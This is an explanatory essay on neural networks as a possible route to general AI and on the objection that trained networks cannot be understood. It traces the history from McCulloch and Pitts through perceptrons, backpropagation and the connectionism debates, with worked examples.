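# Neural networks as a route to artificial general intelligence, and the objection that they cannot be understood

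## What a neural network is and what it means to understand one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can learn and do most kinds of intellectual work that people can, unlike a program that only plays chess or only reads handwriting. One proposed route to it is the artificial neural network, a program of simple connected units whose behaviour depends on numbers learned from data. The proposal is based partly on the brain, a network of cells that gives people their general intelligence. Critics doubt the proposal because, they say, nobody can explain how a trained network works. A few enthusiasts see the same ignorance as a reason for optimism, because they believe intelligence is too complex for anyone to understand and will arise by itself in a large enough system.

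The idea that a network of many simple elements could carry out the computations behind human intelligence came from the study of nerves. It became established only about a hundred years ago, after the debates between the anatomists Golgi and Cajal, according to Stanford HAI's *The Intertwined Quest for Understanding Biological Intelligence and Creating Artificial Intelligence*. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts expressed this idea mathematically. They treated each nerve cell as a logic device that is either on or off and argued that a network of such "all-or-none" cells could do simple calculations, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) recounts. This work led to connectionism, the view that networks of simple units can explain or produce intelligence without explicit rules over symbols. The rival view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's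 *Connectionism* calls the classical theory, holds that the mind resembles a digital computer processing a symbolic language.

### Units, weights and training

Each unit does a small piece of arithmetic. It multiplies every incoming number by a weight, which fixes how strongly one unit affects the next, adds up the products, adds one more constant (the bias) and passes the total through an activation function f. A unit with n inputs therefore gives

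y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A positive weight pushes the receiving unit towards activity and a negative weight holds it back. Units are usually arranged in layers, with input units at one end, output units at the other and hidden units in between. The function f has to be non-linear, meaning that its graph is not a straight line, because otherwise the layers could be replaced by a single weighted sum. The simplest non-linear choice is a threshold: the unit gives 1 (it "fires") if the total is above zero, and 0 otherwise. Since all units do much the same sum, connectionists expect the differences between abilities to lie mostly in the weights.

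For any interesting task nobody knows which weights to write down, so the builder leaves the job to training. The builder supplies examples, each an input paired with the right answer, and a loss function, which measures how far the network's answers miss. Gradient descent then changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, again and again. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, give the rule in one line:

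θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

Here θ is the list of weights and biases, t counts the steps, and L is the loss. The gradient ∇L gives, for each number in θ, how steeply the loss would rise if that number increased slightly. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Suppose a network has a single weight w, an input of 1, a correct answer of 1 and the loss (w − 1)². At w = 0 the slope is −2, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the weight moves to 0.2 and the loss falls from 1 to 0.64. The next step moves the weight to 0.36. Training a large network follows the same procedure but updates all the weights at once. The builder then tests the network on examples held back from training.

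### A network small enough to read

Some networks are simple enough to understand completely. Let the inputs x₁ and x₂ each be 0 or 1. Hidden unit A fires when x₁ + x₂ exceeds 0.5, and hidden unit B fires when x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1.5. The output unit fires when A minus B exceeds 0.5. There are only four possible inputs:

| x₁ | x₂ | x₁ + x₂ | A | B | A − B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
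| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The output is on when exactly one input is on, a function that no single threshold unit can compute. The hidden units are just as easy to interpret. A is on when at least one input is on, B is on when both are, and the output unit subtracts B from A. Each of the three units has two weights and a bias, making nine numbers in total: 1, 1 and −0.5 for A, 1, 1 and −1.5 for B, and 1, −1 and −0.5 for the output.

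Anyone who has followed the table can also predict the effect of changing the network. If B's threshold were raised from 1.5 to 2.5, B would never fire, so the network would compute plain "or".

The four answers alone would not reveal any of this, because a different network can give the same answers. Suppose unit C fires when x₁ − x₂ exceeds 0.5, unit D fires when x₂ − x₁ exceeds 0.5, and the output fires when C + D exceeds 0.5. This network also has nine numbers and computes "one or the other but not both", but its hidden unit C detects "only the first" and D detects "only the second".

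Wegner notes in a newsletter that modern networks often have millions or even billions of such numbers. Reading a billion of them aloud at one a second would take nearly 32 years, and there is no reason to think the reader could then describe what the network does as briefly as "one or the other but not both".

### What builders know and what they do not

Researchers nevertheless know a good deal about every network. Simon and colleagues list four components: the architecture (which units connect to which, and what function each applies), the data, the task as expressed by the loss, and the learning rule with its starting values. "Nothing about the learning process is hidden," they write, and a researcher can record every weight and every unit's activity at every step. They attribute the difficulty of understanding networks to complexity, because the four components interact in non-linear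 ways that involve enormous numbers of variables at once.

We lack an account of what the learned weights compute and why training produced them. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code, which students follow in class, can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, the same network has millions of weights. All of them can be inspected, yet neither the two researchers nor anyone they knew felt able to say how the network tells a cat from a dog. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) had described much the same puzzle, in which every connection, every unit's activity, the learning rule and the full history of training are known, but it is still unclear what it would mean to understand the network.

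Lillicrap and Kording count a description as understanding if it is short enough to hold in mind and still enough to do the task. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found such a list for the board game Go, where a few rules always leave out much of the skill. They expect general abilities to be even harder to describe compactly than Go, because so much of what people know consists of particular facts that no formula generates. Adults know, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns carry them, and that one song has red ones. They also suggest a practical test, which is whether a programmer could use the description to write a strong network directly, without training it. The nine-number network above passes because its weights were chosen by hand, but in 2019 no strong image classifier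 did.

In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) call it a blunder to describe networks as mysterious. They point out that engineers designed and built the mechanism, and know what a network is for and which mapping from inputs to outputs it has to approximate. In their view, experts are not especially ignorant about networks just because they cannot predict everything a network does, since the same is true of pendulums and databases.

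The blogger kripken (2026), who works in neuroscience and computer science, replied using the vision scientist David Marr's three levels for describing a system. The computational level is the task, the algorithmic level is the procedure and the way the system represents information, and the implementation level is the physical or programmed detail. For the small network above, the task is to detect exactly one active input, the procedure is "at least one, minus both", and the implementation is nine numbers. The alternative network has the same task but a different procedure. On this account, Guest and colleagues are right about the task and the implementation of large networks, but researchers don't know the procedure.

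The middle level has practical value. An opponent who learns that a chess program looks only three moves ahead can set a trap that works on the fourth move. The opponent would not have learned this from the rules of chess or the machine's wiring.

Guest and colleagues also ask why understanding one unit should not extend to understanding thousands. Kripken answers that physicists who fully understood a single billiard ball still learned something new from statistical mechanics, the theory of how very many particles behave together. This comparison may be too optimistic. Lillicrap and Kording, writing about brains, observe that the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose all trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry effects that go back to birth. The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Kripken concedes that part of the quarrel is over the word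 "understand", and Guest and colleagues accept, in a passage that kripken quotes, that the data stored in compressed form inside a model are not understood.

### Two kinds of opacity

Philosophers call this lack of knowledge opacity. The standard definition comes from *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008). It was written for computer simulations and later applied to today's neural networks. A process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if X does not know, at t, all of its epistemically relevant elements, which are roughly the steps that bear on whether its result deserves belief. It is *essentially* epistemically opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all.

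Whether a network is opaque under this definition depends on the person and the time. The nine-number network was opaque to most readers before they saw the table and no longer is. The definition is also strict, since one unknown relevant step is enough to make a network opaque, and San Pedro (2020), in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, therefore argues for treating opacity as a matter of degree. It also matters which steps count as relevant. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water and produces a mountain of tape in which nobody could pick out the turbulence or the temperature. A complete record of a network's weights may be just as hard to interpret. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys Opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (2026) applies the notion to large language models, networks trained on text, and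 observes that neither users nor engineers can survey the steps to an output in real time. This is hard to dispute, but it shows only that the models are opaque while in use. Whether patient study afterwards could remove that opacity is a separate question, and the word "essentially" in Humphreys's second definition distinguishes opacity that can never be removed from opacity that has not been removed yet.

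Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, draw a further distinction between prediction opacity, which is ignorance of why a trained network gives the output it does, and learning opacity, which is ignorance of how training led to that network. They argue that some learning opacity may be irreducible. One kind of opacity can occur without the other. If gradient descent had produced the nine numbers above (with smooth activation functions, since a hard threshold has no useful slope to follow), anyone could read off what the network does, but it might still be unclear why training had settled on "at least one, minus both" and not on the other solution. The result could well have depended on the random starting weights, and sensitivity to them is one of the sources of learning opacity that Stein and Raidl examine.

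Both kinds differ from ordinary secrecy. A company may refuse to publish its weights, and a user may lack the training to read them, but an expert with full access faces neither obstacle. The phrase "black box" blurs this distinction. Chirimuuta objects that artificial networks are not literally black boxes, because their builders know so much about their internal architecture and workings.

### The argument from the brain

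The case for expecting general intelligence from networks is easier to examine when its steps stand apart:

1. The human brain produces general intelligence.
2. The brain is a network of neurons, and its intelligence comes from the way they connect and signal.
3. An artificial network can reproduce whatever in that arrangement matters for intelligence.
4. Training can find weights that do so.
5. Therefore training an artificial neural network can produce AGI.

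Hassabis et al. (2017), in *Neuroscience Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, give a well-known version of the first premise when they call the human brain "the only existing proof" that such an intelligence is possible. Their conclusion is more modest than step 5. They reason that the space of possible designs is vast and probably contains few that work, so AI researchers would do well to study the one known success. A speaker on a panel at CBMM, a research centre at MIT, has since remarked that there is arguably more than one intelligence now. That would weaken the word "only" but not the premise itself.

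The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports the second premise, stating that "The brain is indeed a neural net." It adds that, like brains, networks that lose some units tend to get slightly worse, whereas a conventional program with missing parts tends to fail outright.

Most of the disagreement concerns the third and fourth premises. Artificial units leave out the variety of real neurons and the effects of hormones and neurotransmitters, and it is far from clear that the brain has the reverse connections that the usual training method would need. Kripken cites proofs that a large enough network can approximate any function from inputs to outputs and, when run in a loop, can carry out any algorithm. These proofs give the third premise some support, at least if intelligence is a kind of computation. But they show only that suitable weights exist, not that gradient descent will find them,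 and kripken considers it an open question whether training searches the whole space of algorithms. Someone could therefore accept the first three premises and reject the fourth, holding that an artificial brain is possible but that nobody will get one by training.

### What opacity may put in doubt

Those who raise the opacity objection start from the fact that people do not understand trained networks, but it has led them to doubt quite different things.

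Some doubt that networks will work. One argument, on *[SEQ RERUN] Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, a discussion page about a 2008 essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that people must truly understand what they are trying to make in order to make actual progress. This challenges the fourth premise of the argument from the brain, because a builder with no theory of intelligence would have no good reason to expect training to arrive at intelligence by chance. A reader replies on the same page that machine learning routinely produces algorithms that people do not understand and that outperform the alternatives.

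Others accept that neural networks work but doubt that they explain anything. Neuroscientists use artificial networks as models of the brain, and Crook and Kästner's *Don't Fear the Bogeyman* describes, and rejects, the worry that this amounts to "trading one black box for another". The complaint extends beyond neuroscience. Deep networks, those with many hidden layers, predict and classify well, but critics often claim that they give no understanding of the phenomena they predict. Some philosophers have recently argued that they do, and Beisbart's *Digging deeper with deep learning?* tries to resolve the dispute. The doubt is serious for connectionism even if the networks work, because connectionists hoped to explain the mind as well as imitate it.

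Some people also doubt that neural networks can be trusted. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, gives the example of a network that sorts medical images into cancer and non-cancer by using non-medical information in the image. Such a network could score very well for reasons that have nothing to do with cancer, and scientists find these shortcuts hard to anticipate when they cannot interpret what the network relies on. The philosophers Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, take the other side. They argue that people trusted microscopes before they understood them, and that an opaque method can earn trust through its record, provided that independent methods can check it.

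Evidence that resolves one of these doubts may not resolve the others. A network that beats every Go champion removes the doubt about success, at least for Go. But it can do this without anyone learning from it what makes a move good or being able to predict how it would respond to a very strange position.

People who hold what one may call the mystical-complexity view accept the opacity and are untroubled by it. They believe that intelligence is too complex to be understood, and that it will arise from a large enough tangle of parts. Guest and colleagues use "mysterianism" for the idea that nobody can understand the human mind, which is close to the first claim but implies nothing about size. The second claim relies on emergence, in which a whole behaves in a way that none of its parts does alone. Emergence need not be mysterious. The three units in the nine-number network together detect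 "one or the other but not both", which none of them detects from its own inputs alone, and the table shows exactly how. People who hold the mystical view also believe that no such table is possible for intelligence, and that builders can do without one.

One can accept the facts about scale without accepting this view. In *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, Ganguli (2026) writes that vision, language and reasoning emerged in AI systems in a very unintuitive way, from scaling up large networks on large amounts of data, and that there is barely any scientific understanding of what these systems can do or where they fail. Ganguli finds this alarming and concludes that a science of such systems is urgently needed.

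## From the first networks to the revival of the 1980s, 1943–1995

In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), McCulloch and Pitts asked what a network could compute if its structure stayed the same over time, so that it could not learn. Their idealised cell fires if at least a fixed number of its excitatory inputs, its threshold, are active together, unless any inhibitory input is active. A cell with two excitatory inputs computes "and" if its threshold is two, and "or" if its threshold is one. They showed that logic of this kind can describe the behaviour of any net, with some extra apparatus for nets that contain loops. They also showed that for any logical expression that meets certain conditions, there is a net that behaves as the expression describes.

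McCulloch and Pitts knew that real nerve cells change with experience. They argued that for every net that learns, one can invent a fictitious net with fixed connections that behaves in the same way, so the logic still applies. But they warned that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation". They regarded learning as a lasting physical change in the nervous system, which their calculus did not explain. When networks came back into fashion in the 1980s, psychologists quarrelled over much the same distinction between reproducing a behaviour and explaining it.

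### Von Neumann and Turing on machines that nobody can follow

In his 1948 lecture *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, the mathematician John von Neumann concluded from the 1943 result that some finite network can carry out any behaviour that can be described completely and unambiguously in a finite number of words. This refuted the common claim that no mechanism could perform certain mental functions, at least for functions that could be fully specified. However, the network might be too large to fit inside a skull, and some behaviour might be too difficult to describe completely.

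Von Neumann used triangles to show how hard visual recognition is to describe. It is easy to say how an organism might recognise that two ordinary triangles are alike. But people also recognise triangles with curved sides, triangles with gaps in their outlines, and triangles that consist only of shading. The description grows with every case, and its limits become unclear. Recognising triangles is also only a tiny part of the general ability to see that one thing looks like another, which might take thousands or millions of volumes to describe. Von Neumann therefore conjectured that "the connection pattern of the visual brain itself" might be the simplest definition of visual analogy. In simple cases a principle is shorter than a description of the network that embodies it, but in very complex cases the description of the network might be shorter.

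He offered this as a possibility and did not recommend giving up on theory. He called it "logical mysticism" to deny that words can describe any single piece of behaviour. He also thought engineers were unlikely to build automata much more complex than those of the 1940s without an advanced theory of automata and information, and he thought it inconceivable that they could build something as complex as the human nervous system without one. This is an early version of the doubt that networks will work if nobody understands them.

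A machine that learns might escape that doubt, since nobody has to describe its behaviour beforehand. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, turned to learning machines partly because writing programs was so slow. He would have been surprised if a machine needed more than 10⁹ binary digits of storage to do well at his imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at that rate for fifty years would produce about 1.1 × 10⁹ digits, if they threw nothing away. He proposed instead to write a program for a child's mind and then educate it, hoping that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets".

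Turing expected that the teacher of a child machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. Someone who uses a machine for calculation, by contrast, wants a clear picture of its state at every moment. Turing did not think the teacher's ignorance was a reason to expect failure. He supposed that intelligent behaviour departs slightly from the complete discipline of calculation, so aiming for intelligence meant losing some oversight. His child machine did not have to be a neural network, but his remark fits trained networks well. He acknowledged that he had little evidence the method would succeed. He had tried to teach a child machine himself, but his teaching method was "too unorthodox" for him to count the attempt as a success.

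### The perceptron and the proofs of 1969

In the late 1950s, the American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed a neural network that could learn, the perceptron. It had a grid of light sensors, called the "retina", and a layer of association units that each received signals from some of the sensors. An output unit fired if the weighted sum of the association units' activity exceeded a threshold. Training changed only the weights into the output unit. If the unit gave the right answer for an example, the weights stayed the same. If it failed to fire when it should have, each association unit's activity was added to its weight. If it fired when it should not have, the activity was subtracted.

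The attraction of this rule is that it comes with a guarantee. Write w for the list of weights and x for the activities that an example produces, counting the bias as one more weight, and reverse the sign of x for examples where the output should stay off, so that a correct answer always means that the weighted sum w·x is positive. Suppose that some list of weights w* of length 1 gets every example right with a margin of at least γ, and that no x is longer than R. Starting from w = 0, each correction adds x to w. That raises w·w* by at least γ. It raises the squared length of w by at most R², because w·x was not positive when the mistake occurred. After k corrections, then,

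kγ ≤ w·w* ≤ |w| ≤ R√k, and so k ≤ (R/γ)²

The rule must stop after a limited number of corrections if suitable weights exist. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, AI researchers at MIT, studied the cases where no such weights exist. In their book *Perceptrons* (1969), they defined the *order* of a task as the smallest number k for which a perceptron can do the task when each association unit depends on at most k points of the retina. Perceptrons suit tasks of low order, because they can reach the answer by adding up many simple local observations. If the order rises with the size of the retina, such observations are no longer enough, and the approach loses its advantage.

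Their best-known example is parity, the task of saying whether the number of active points is odd. With two points this is "one or the other but not both". Minsky and Papert proved that for n points the order is n, so at least one association unit has to look at the entire retina. The idea of the proof is to exploit the fact that shuffling the points does not change their parity:

1. Suppose that a perceptron computes parity with units that each see at most k of the n points. Average its weighted sum over all possible shuffles of the points. Since every shuffled version gives the right answer, the average does too.
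2. The average depends only on how many points are active. Call that number m. Any function of k on-or-off points is a sum of products of at most k of them, and averaging turns each product into a polynomial in m of degree at most k. The total is therefore such a polynomial as well.
3. This polynomial has to lie below the threshold at m = 0, above it at m = 1, below it at m = 2, and so on up to m = n. A curve that crosses the same level n times has degree at least n, so k cannot be smaller than n.

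Another task was to determine whether a figure on the retina is connected, meaning all in one piece. Minsky and Papert proved that the order of this task grows without limit as the retina grows. The argument is easiest to see for association units that each cover only a small region. Suppose a figure has three long horizontal lines, one above the other, and a short link at each end that joins the middle line to either the top or the bottom one. The figure is connected only when the links go to different lines, because if both go to the same line, the remaining line is separate. No unit covers both ends, so the weighted sum consists of a contribution from the left end, one from the right end and a constant for the middle. The sums for the two connected figures therefore have the same total as those for the two disconnected figures, because each pair contains both versions of each end. But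 recognizing connectedness would require a sum above the threshold for both connected figures and for neither disconnected one, which is impossible if the totals are equal.

These proofs concern a machine with a single layer of association units that each see a limited part of the retina. They do not apply in the same way to networks with more layers. The nine-number network from the previous section computes the parity of two inputs. Copies of it can find the parity of 100 points by combining the points in pairs, then combining the results in pairs until one remains. This takes 99 copies and seven rounds, and no unit receives more than two signals. The proofs also do not show whether training could find such weights. Minsky and Papert suspected that extending the machine to more layers would be fruitless, but they presented this as a judgement, not a theorem.

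Reviewers objected that a related set of proofs, about recognising a pattern inside a larger scene, applied only to simple three-layer networks. In *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, Minsky (1990) replied that most of the theorems were quite general and that the critics could see this by extending the proofs themselves, but he did not extend them in the essay. For parity, at least, the limit on what each unit sees disappears once the network can have more layers.

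People often blame *Perceptrons* for the decline of neural network research in the 1970s, but Minsky gives two other reasons. He recalls that symbolic programs improved so fast in the 1960s that they soon outclassed networks, and that networks needed more memory and computing power than anyone had. Both reasons are plausible, though Minsky had a stake in the question.

### What backpropagation added

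By 1969 researchers knew that hidden units with adjustable weights could do more than a perceptron, but they lacked a good way to train them. The perceptron rule compares a unit's output with the right answer, and the training examples give no right answer for a hidden unit. When a network made a mistake, researchers had no good way to work out how much each weight in the earlier layers had contributed to it.

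Backpropagation answers this with the chain rule of calculus. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method famous in 1986, though others had found versions of it before. It requires units with a smooth activation function f in place of the hard threshold. Let zⱼ be the total input to unit j and let δⱼ be the rate at which the loss rises as zⱼ rises. For an output unit δ follows directly from the error. For a hidden unit j it follows from the units k that j feeds:

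δⱼ = f′(zⱼ) × Σₖ wₖⱼδₖ

Here wₖⱼ is the weight from unit j to unit k. Each unit that a hidden unit influences thus contributes to the hidden unit's error in proportion to the weight between them. The slope of the loss with respect to the weight from unit i to unit j is δⱼ times the activity of i, and gradient descent uses this slope to adjust the weight.

A chain with one hidden unit shows how this works. The example omits the bend in f to keep the arithmetic short. The input is 1, the weight into the hidden unit is 0.5 and the weight into the output unit is 2, so the output is 1. The right answer is 2, so the loss, measured as squared error, is 1. The slope of the loss with respect to the output is −2. Multiplying this by the hidden activity of 0.5 gives a slope of −1 for the second weight. Multiplying it instead by the second weight and then by the input gives a slope of −4 for the first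 weight. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights become 0.9 and 2.1, the output rises to 1.89 and the loss drops to about 0.012.

Backpropagation computes all the slopes in one forward pass and one backward pass, which made larger networks practical. Estimating the same slopes by changing each weight slightly in turn and rerunning the network would take about a million runs per step for a network with a million weights.

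Gradient descent has no guarantee like the perceptron's, because it can stop at weights that are only better than their neighbours. Minsky complained in 1990 that researchers still had little theory of how hard it is to find good weights. He also said, fairly for the time, that most publications reported successes on small problems without addressing whether the method would scale up.

The small successes were still striking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes NETtalk, a network that Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained in 1987 to turn written English into speech sounds. Recordings made during training progress from noise to babbling, then to something like double-talk, and finally to fairly good pronunciation, even for text outside the training set. Rumelhart and McClelland trained another network on the past tenses of 460 verbs. Like children, it went through a stage of adding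 regular endings to irregular verbs, as in "broked". The linguists Pinker and Prince objected in 1988 that it did badly on some regular verbs outside its training set, and took this as a sign that networks match patterns but do not master rules.

The mood changed suddenly. Late in 1985 Seymour Papert took part in a meeting to plan an issue of the journal *Dædalus* on AI. In *One AI or Many?* he recalls that he would not have believed then that connectionism would soon spread beyond the technical journals and become the central topic in discussions of AI.

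### Can networks have systematic thoughts?

After Pinker and Prince found a weakness in one network, Fodor and Pylyshyn criticized the whole approach in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They accepted that connectionists, like classical theorists, believe in mental states that represent things. But they argued that only classical theorists also believe in a "language of thought", in which complex representations are built from parts as sentences are built from words.

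Fodor and Pylyshyn begin by observing that human thought is systematic, in that anyone who can think that Anna loves Ben can also think that Ben loves Anna. In a language of thought, this follows because both thoughts have the same parts in a different arrangement. A network, by contrast, could have a unit for "Anna loves Ben" and none for "Ben loves Anna". Someone might add the missing unit, or training might produce it, but nothing about networks as such requires it. If connectionist networks have no representations with parts, they fail to explain why thought is systematic. If they do have them, they are a way of building a symbol system out of neurons, and the classical theory still explains the mind. A psychologist would then learn about as much from studying the network as someone trying to understand a word processor would learn from studying transistors.

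Some connectionists, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "implementational", think the brain is a neural net and, at a more abstract level, also a symbol processor. "Radical" connectionists reject symbols altogether, arguing that symbolic theories poorly explain how people use context, generalise spontaneously and cope with damage.

The physicist and cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky tried to avoid choosing between symbolic rules and networks. He argued that, at the lower level, a network satisfies many soft numerical constraints at once, any of which can be outweighed by the others. At the higher level, the result can look like competence in hard rules. But nothing in the network looks up the rules and follows them, so they are only an approximate description, and actual performance will typically depart from them. On this view, the symbolic theory is accurate enough for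 many purposes, but it goes wrong in ways that only the lower level can explain.

Smolensky also showed how a pattern of activity could contain parts. Let the pattern for Anna be (1, 0) and the pattern for Ben (0, 1). If the network simply adds them, it gets (1, 1) whichever of the two does the loving. His tensor products, from 1990, first combine each person with a role by multiplying every number in the person's pattern by every number in the role's pattern. Let the role of lover be (1, 0) and that of loved one (0, 1), and write each product as a small grid with a row for each number in the person's pattern:

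| Thought | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| Anna loves Ben | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Ben loves Anna | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The two thoughts now have different patterns made from the same components. To identify the lover, the network multiplies each row by the pattern for the lover role and adds up the results. For "Anna loves Ben" this gives (1, 0), which is Anna. The method also works when the patterns for people and roles are spread over many units, as long as the role patterns are different enough from one another.

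A classicist can argue that a network with roles and fillers does not escape the dilemma, because it merely implements symbols. A connectionist can reply that its patterns blend and degrade in ways that ordinary symbols do not. The same encyclopedia article suggests that, given such hybrids, the presence of symbols in the brain may be a matter of degree. Jeffrey Elman's network of 1991 challenged the other side of the dilemma. He trained it to predict the next word in sentences with a vocabulary of 23 words, far smaller than that of English. Without being given grammar rules, it learned to match a verb with a distant noun across intervening clauses ("any man that chases dogs that chase cats runs"), including in sentences that were not in its training data.

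The dilemma matters less for general intelligence than for psychology. If a trained network came to implement a symbol system, Fodor and Pylyshyn would have been right about how to explain thought, but the network would still think systematically. Only the first option, a network that cannot think systematically at all, would block the route to AGI.

### Opacity as a defect

Minsky agreed with neither camp and wanted systems that combined symbolic and connectionist parts. He considered opacity the most serious limitation of networks on their own. His "Problem of Opacity" is that other parts of the same mind cannot use the knowledge in a network's numbers, because it is not accessible outside that network. This differs from the usual complaint that researchers cannot read the weights.

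He argued that this should eventually limit learning. A learner that fails at a hard problem needs to find out which of its ideas was wrong and try a variation on it. In a distributed network, each piece of knowledge is spread over many weights and each weight serves many pieces of knowledge. No idea is represented separately, which makes it hard to find the faulty one or formulate a new hypothesis. This weakness does not show on small problems. Larger problems require concepts at an intermediate level, larger than a single weight and smaller than the whole network, and a network that does not form them should slow down and stop improving.

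The nine-number network illustrates Minsky's point, although the example is not his. Someone who knows that its hidden units mean "at least one" and "both" can reuse them for other tasks, while someone who has only the nine numbers has to start again. His own example, from logic, shows that symbols can be opaque too. The formula "A and B, or A and C, or A and D, or B and C, or B and D, or C and D" is easier to use once somebody notices that it means "at least two of the four".

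The argument is weaker than it first appears, as its author partly admitted. He wrote that networks might fail only at scales "quite large enough for our purposes". He also believed that brains have the same defect. In his theory, a mind consists of many small agents, most of which know almost nothing about how the others work. Some form rough models of others by watching what they do, "as though they were like miniature scientists". A mind could therefore be intelligent even though each part was opaque inside. He ruled out only a large, uniform network with no internal divisions, and he did not estimate the size at which it would fail. He also assumed that training would not produce useful intermediate concepts by itself, which experiments can test.

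Minsky also considered the argument from the brain. Some enthusiasts, he wrote, might hope to build a single huge net that learns everything by itself. He granted that this was possible in principle, because human brains came from "one great learning-search". But that search took evolution about a billion years and the lives of octillions of ancestors. He accepted that suitable weights exist and doubted that finding them was practical. He also noted with some irritation that many connectionists seemed to rejoice in the opacity of their networks. In 1988 the computer designer Danny Hillis had argued hopefully that intelligence could emerge without anyone understanding it.

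### Is a network that reads a theory of reading?

The cognitive psychologist Michael McCloskey did not dispute that networks could work, but in *Networks and Theories* (1991) he argued that connectionist networks are neither theories of human cognition nor simulations of such theories, although they may help people develop theories. His main example was Seidenberg and McClelland's model of reading aloud, from *A distributed, developmental model of word recognition and naming*. After training, their network produced a word's pronunciation from its spelling. It used neither explicit pronunciation rules nor a list of words, yet it reproduced several patterns in how quickly and accurately people read.

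Suppose a psychologist receives a sealed box that reads words aloud just as people do. It hesitates over the same rare, irregular words and, when damaged, makes the same mistakes as patients with brain injuries. The psychologist could not publish the box as a theory of reading, because it does not explain how reading works. Finding a few hundred units and their weights inside would not change this. A theory must specify what knowledge a reader has, how that knowledge is organised and how the reader uses it on a particular word. The people who build a trained network can give its equations and describe in general terms how knowledge is spread over the weights, but they cannot say what knowledge about the letters "int" lets the network pronounce both "mint" and "pint".

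Anyone who builds a network to model reading has to choose the number of hidden units, the learning rate, how units represent letters and sounds, and much else. A theory of reading does not specify most of these choices. If the network matches human data, the match may come from the ideas the modeller wanted to test or from an incidental choice. It is hard to tell which without knowing how the network works.

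Matching behaviour is weak evidence in any case, as the two nine-number networks with the same answers and different hidden units showed. Berkeley, in *Connectionism Reconsidered*, gives the example of pocket calculators, which he says don't multiply the way children learn to at school. To multiply 13 by 11, the calculator's method repeatedly halves 13, dropping remainders (13, 6, 3, 1), doubles 11 alongside it (11, 22, 44, 88), and adds the doubled numbers that stand beside odd ones: 11 + 44 + 88 = 143. Nobody could learn how children multiply by studying such a calculator, however accurate it is. Following the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, Berkeley calls two systems weakly equivalent if they give the same answers and strongly equivalent if they also reach them in the same way. Only strong equivalence allows direct conclusions about the mind from the model.

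McCloskey did think networks could be useful in the way animal models are in medicine. Researchers can run experiments on a mouse with a disease that they cannot run on a patient, and the results may lead to a theory of the disease, even though the mouse itself is not one. A network is even more convenient, because an experimenter can record every unit and undo any damage.

Mark Seidenberg, one of the makers of the reading network, replied in *Connectionist Models and Cognitive Theory* (1993) that researchers can use connectionism in two ways. They can use a network to implement a theory they already have, or they can treat connectionism as a small set of general principles that apply in many domains. As Goldsmith (1998) recounts, Seidenberg borrowed Noam Chomsky's distinction between descriptive and explanatory theories. A descriptive theory is built around experimental data and states the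 regularities in them. On this view, McCloskey was asking for a descriptive theory of reading, while the connectionists wanted an explanatory one.

For example, a descriptive theory might propose separate mechanisms for regular words and exceptions because people are slow to read rare exceptions such as "pint". A connectionist can instead derive the slowness from how training works. Every time the network meets "mint", "hint" or "print", its weights shift towards the common pronunciation. Frequent exceptions such as "have" occur often enough to counteract such shifts, but "pint" does not. This explanation does not use the final weights. It also applies to the past tense, where common irregular verbs stay irregular and rarer ones tend to become regular.

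This seems to me a good answer to part of the complaint. We can understand why a kind of network has a certain tendency without understanding how a particular network pronounces a particular word, and psychologists can test the explanation by varying the supposedly incidental choices and seeing whether the tendency persists. But we still don't know the procedure the network uses. If it pronounces an invented word correctly, we can expect this sort of result from the general principles, but we can't tell from them which of the words it has learned were responsible. The dispute was still going in 1998, when Goldsmith defended connectionism against another psychologist, Green, and remarked that many of Green's points had come up before.

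### Early attempts to read hidden units

A practical response to part of McCloskey's complaint was to find out what hidden units do. Backpropagation had made this an interesting question. Hidden units have to recode the inputs so that the output units can solve the problem. Berkeley therefore suggests that they can be regarded as detectors of the input properties that matter for the task. Nobody chooses these properties in advance.

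Hinton gave the best-known demonstration in 1986. He trained a network on two family trees with the same structure, one English and one Italian. Given a person and a relationship, such as "father", the network had to name the relative. Each person had a separate input unit, so the input did not indicate which people shared a nationality or generation. The signals passed through a small group of hidden units, which forced the network to describe each person with a few numbers. Hinton examined the weights into these units and found that one unit mainly separated the English from the Italians, another reflected a person's generation, and another reflected their branch of the family.

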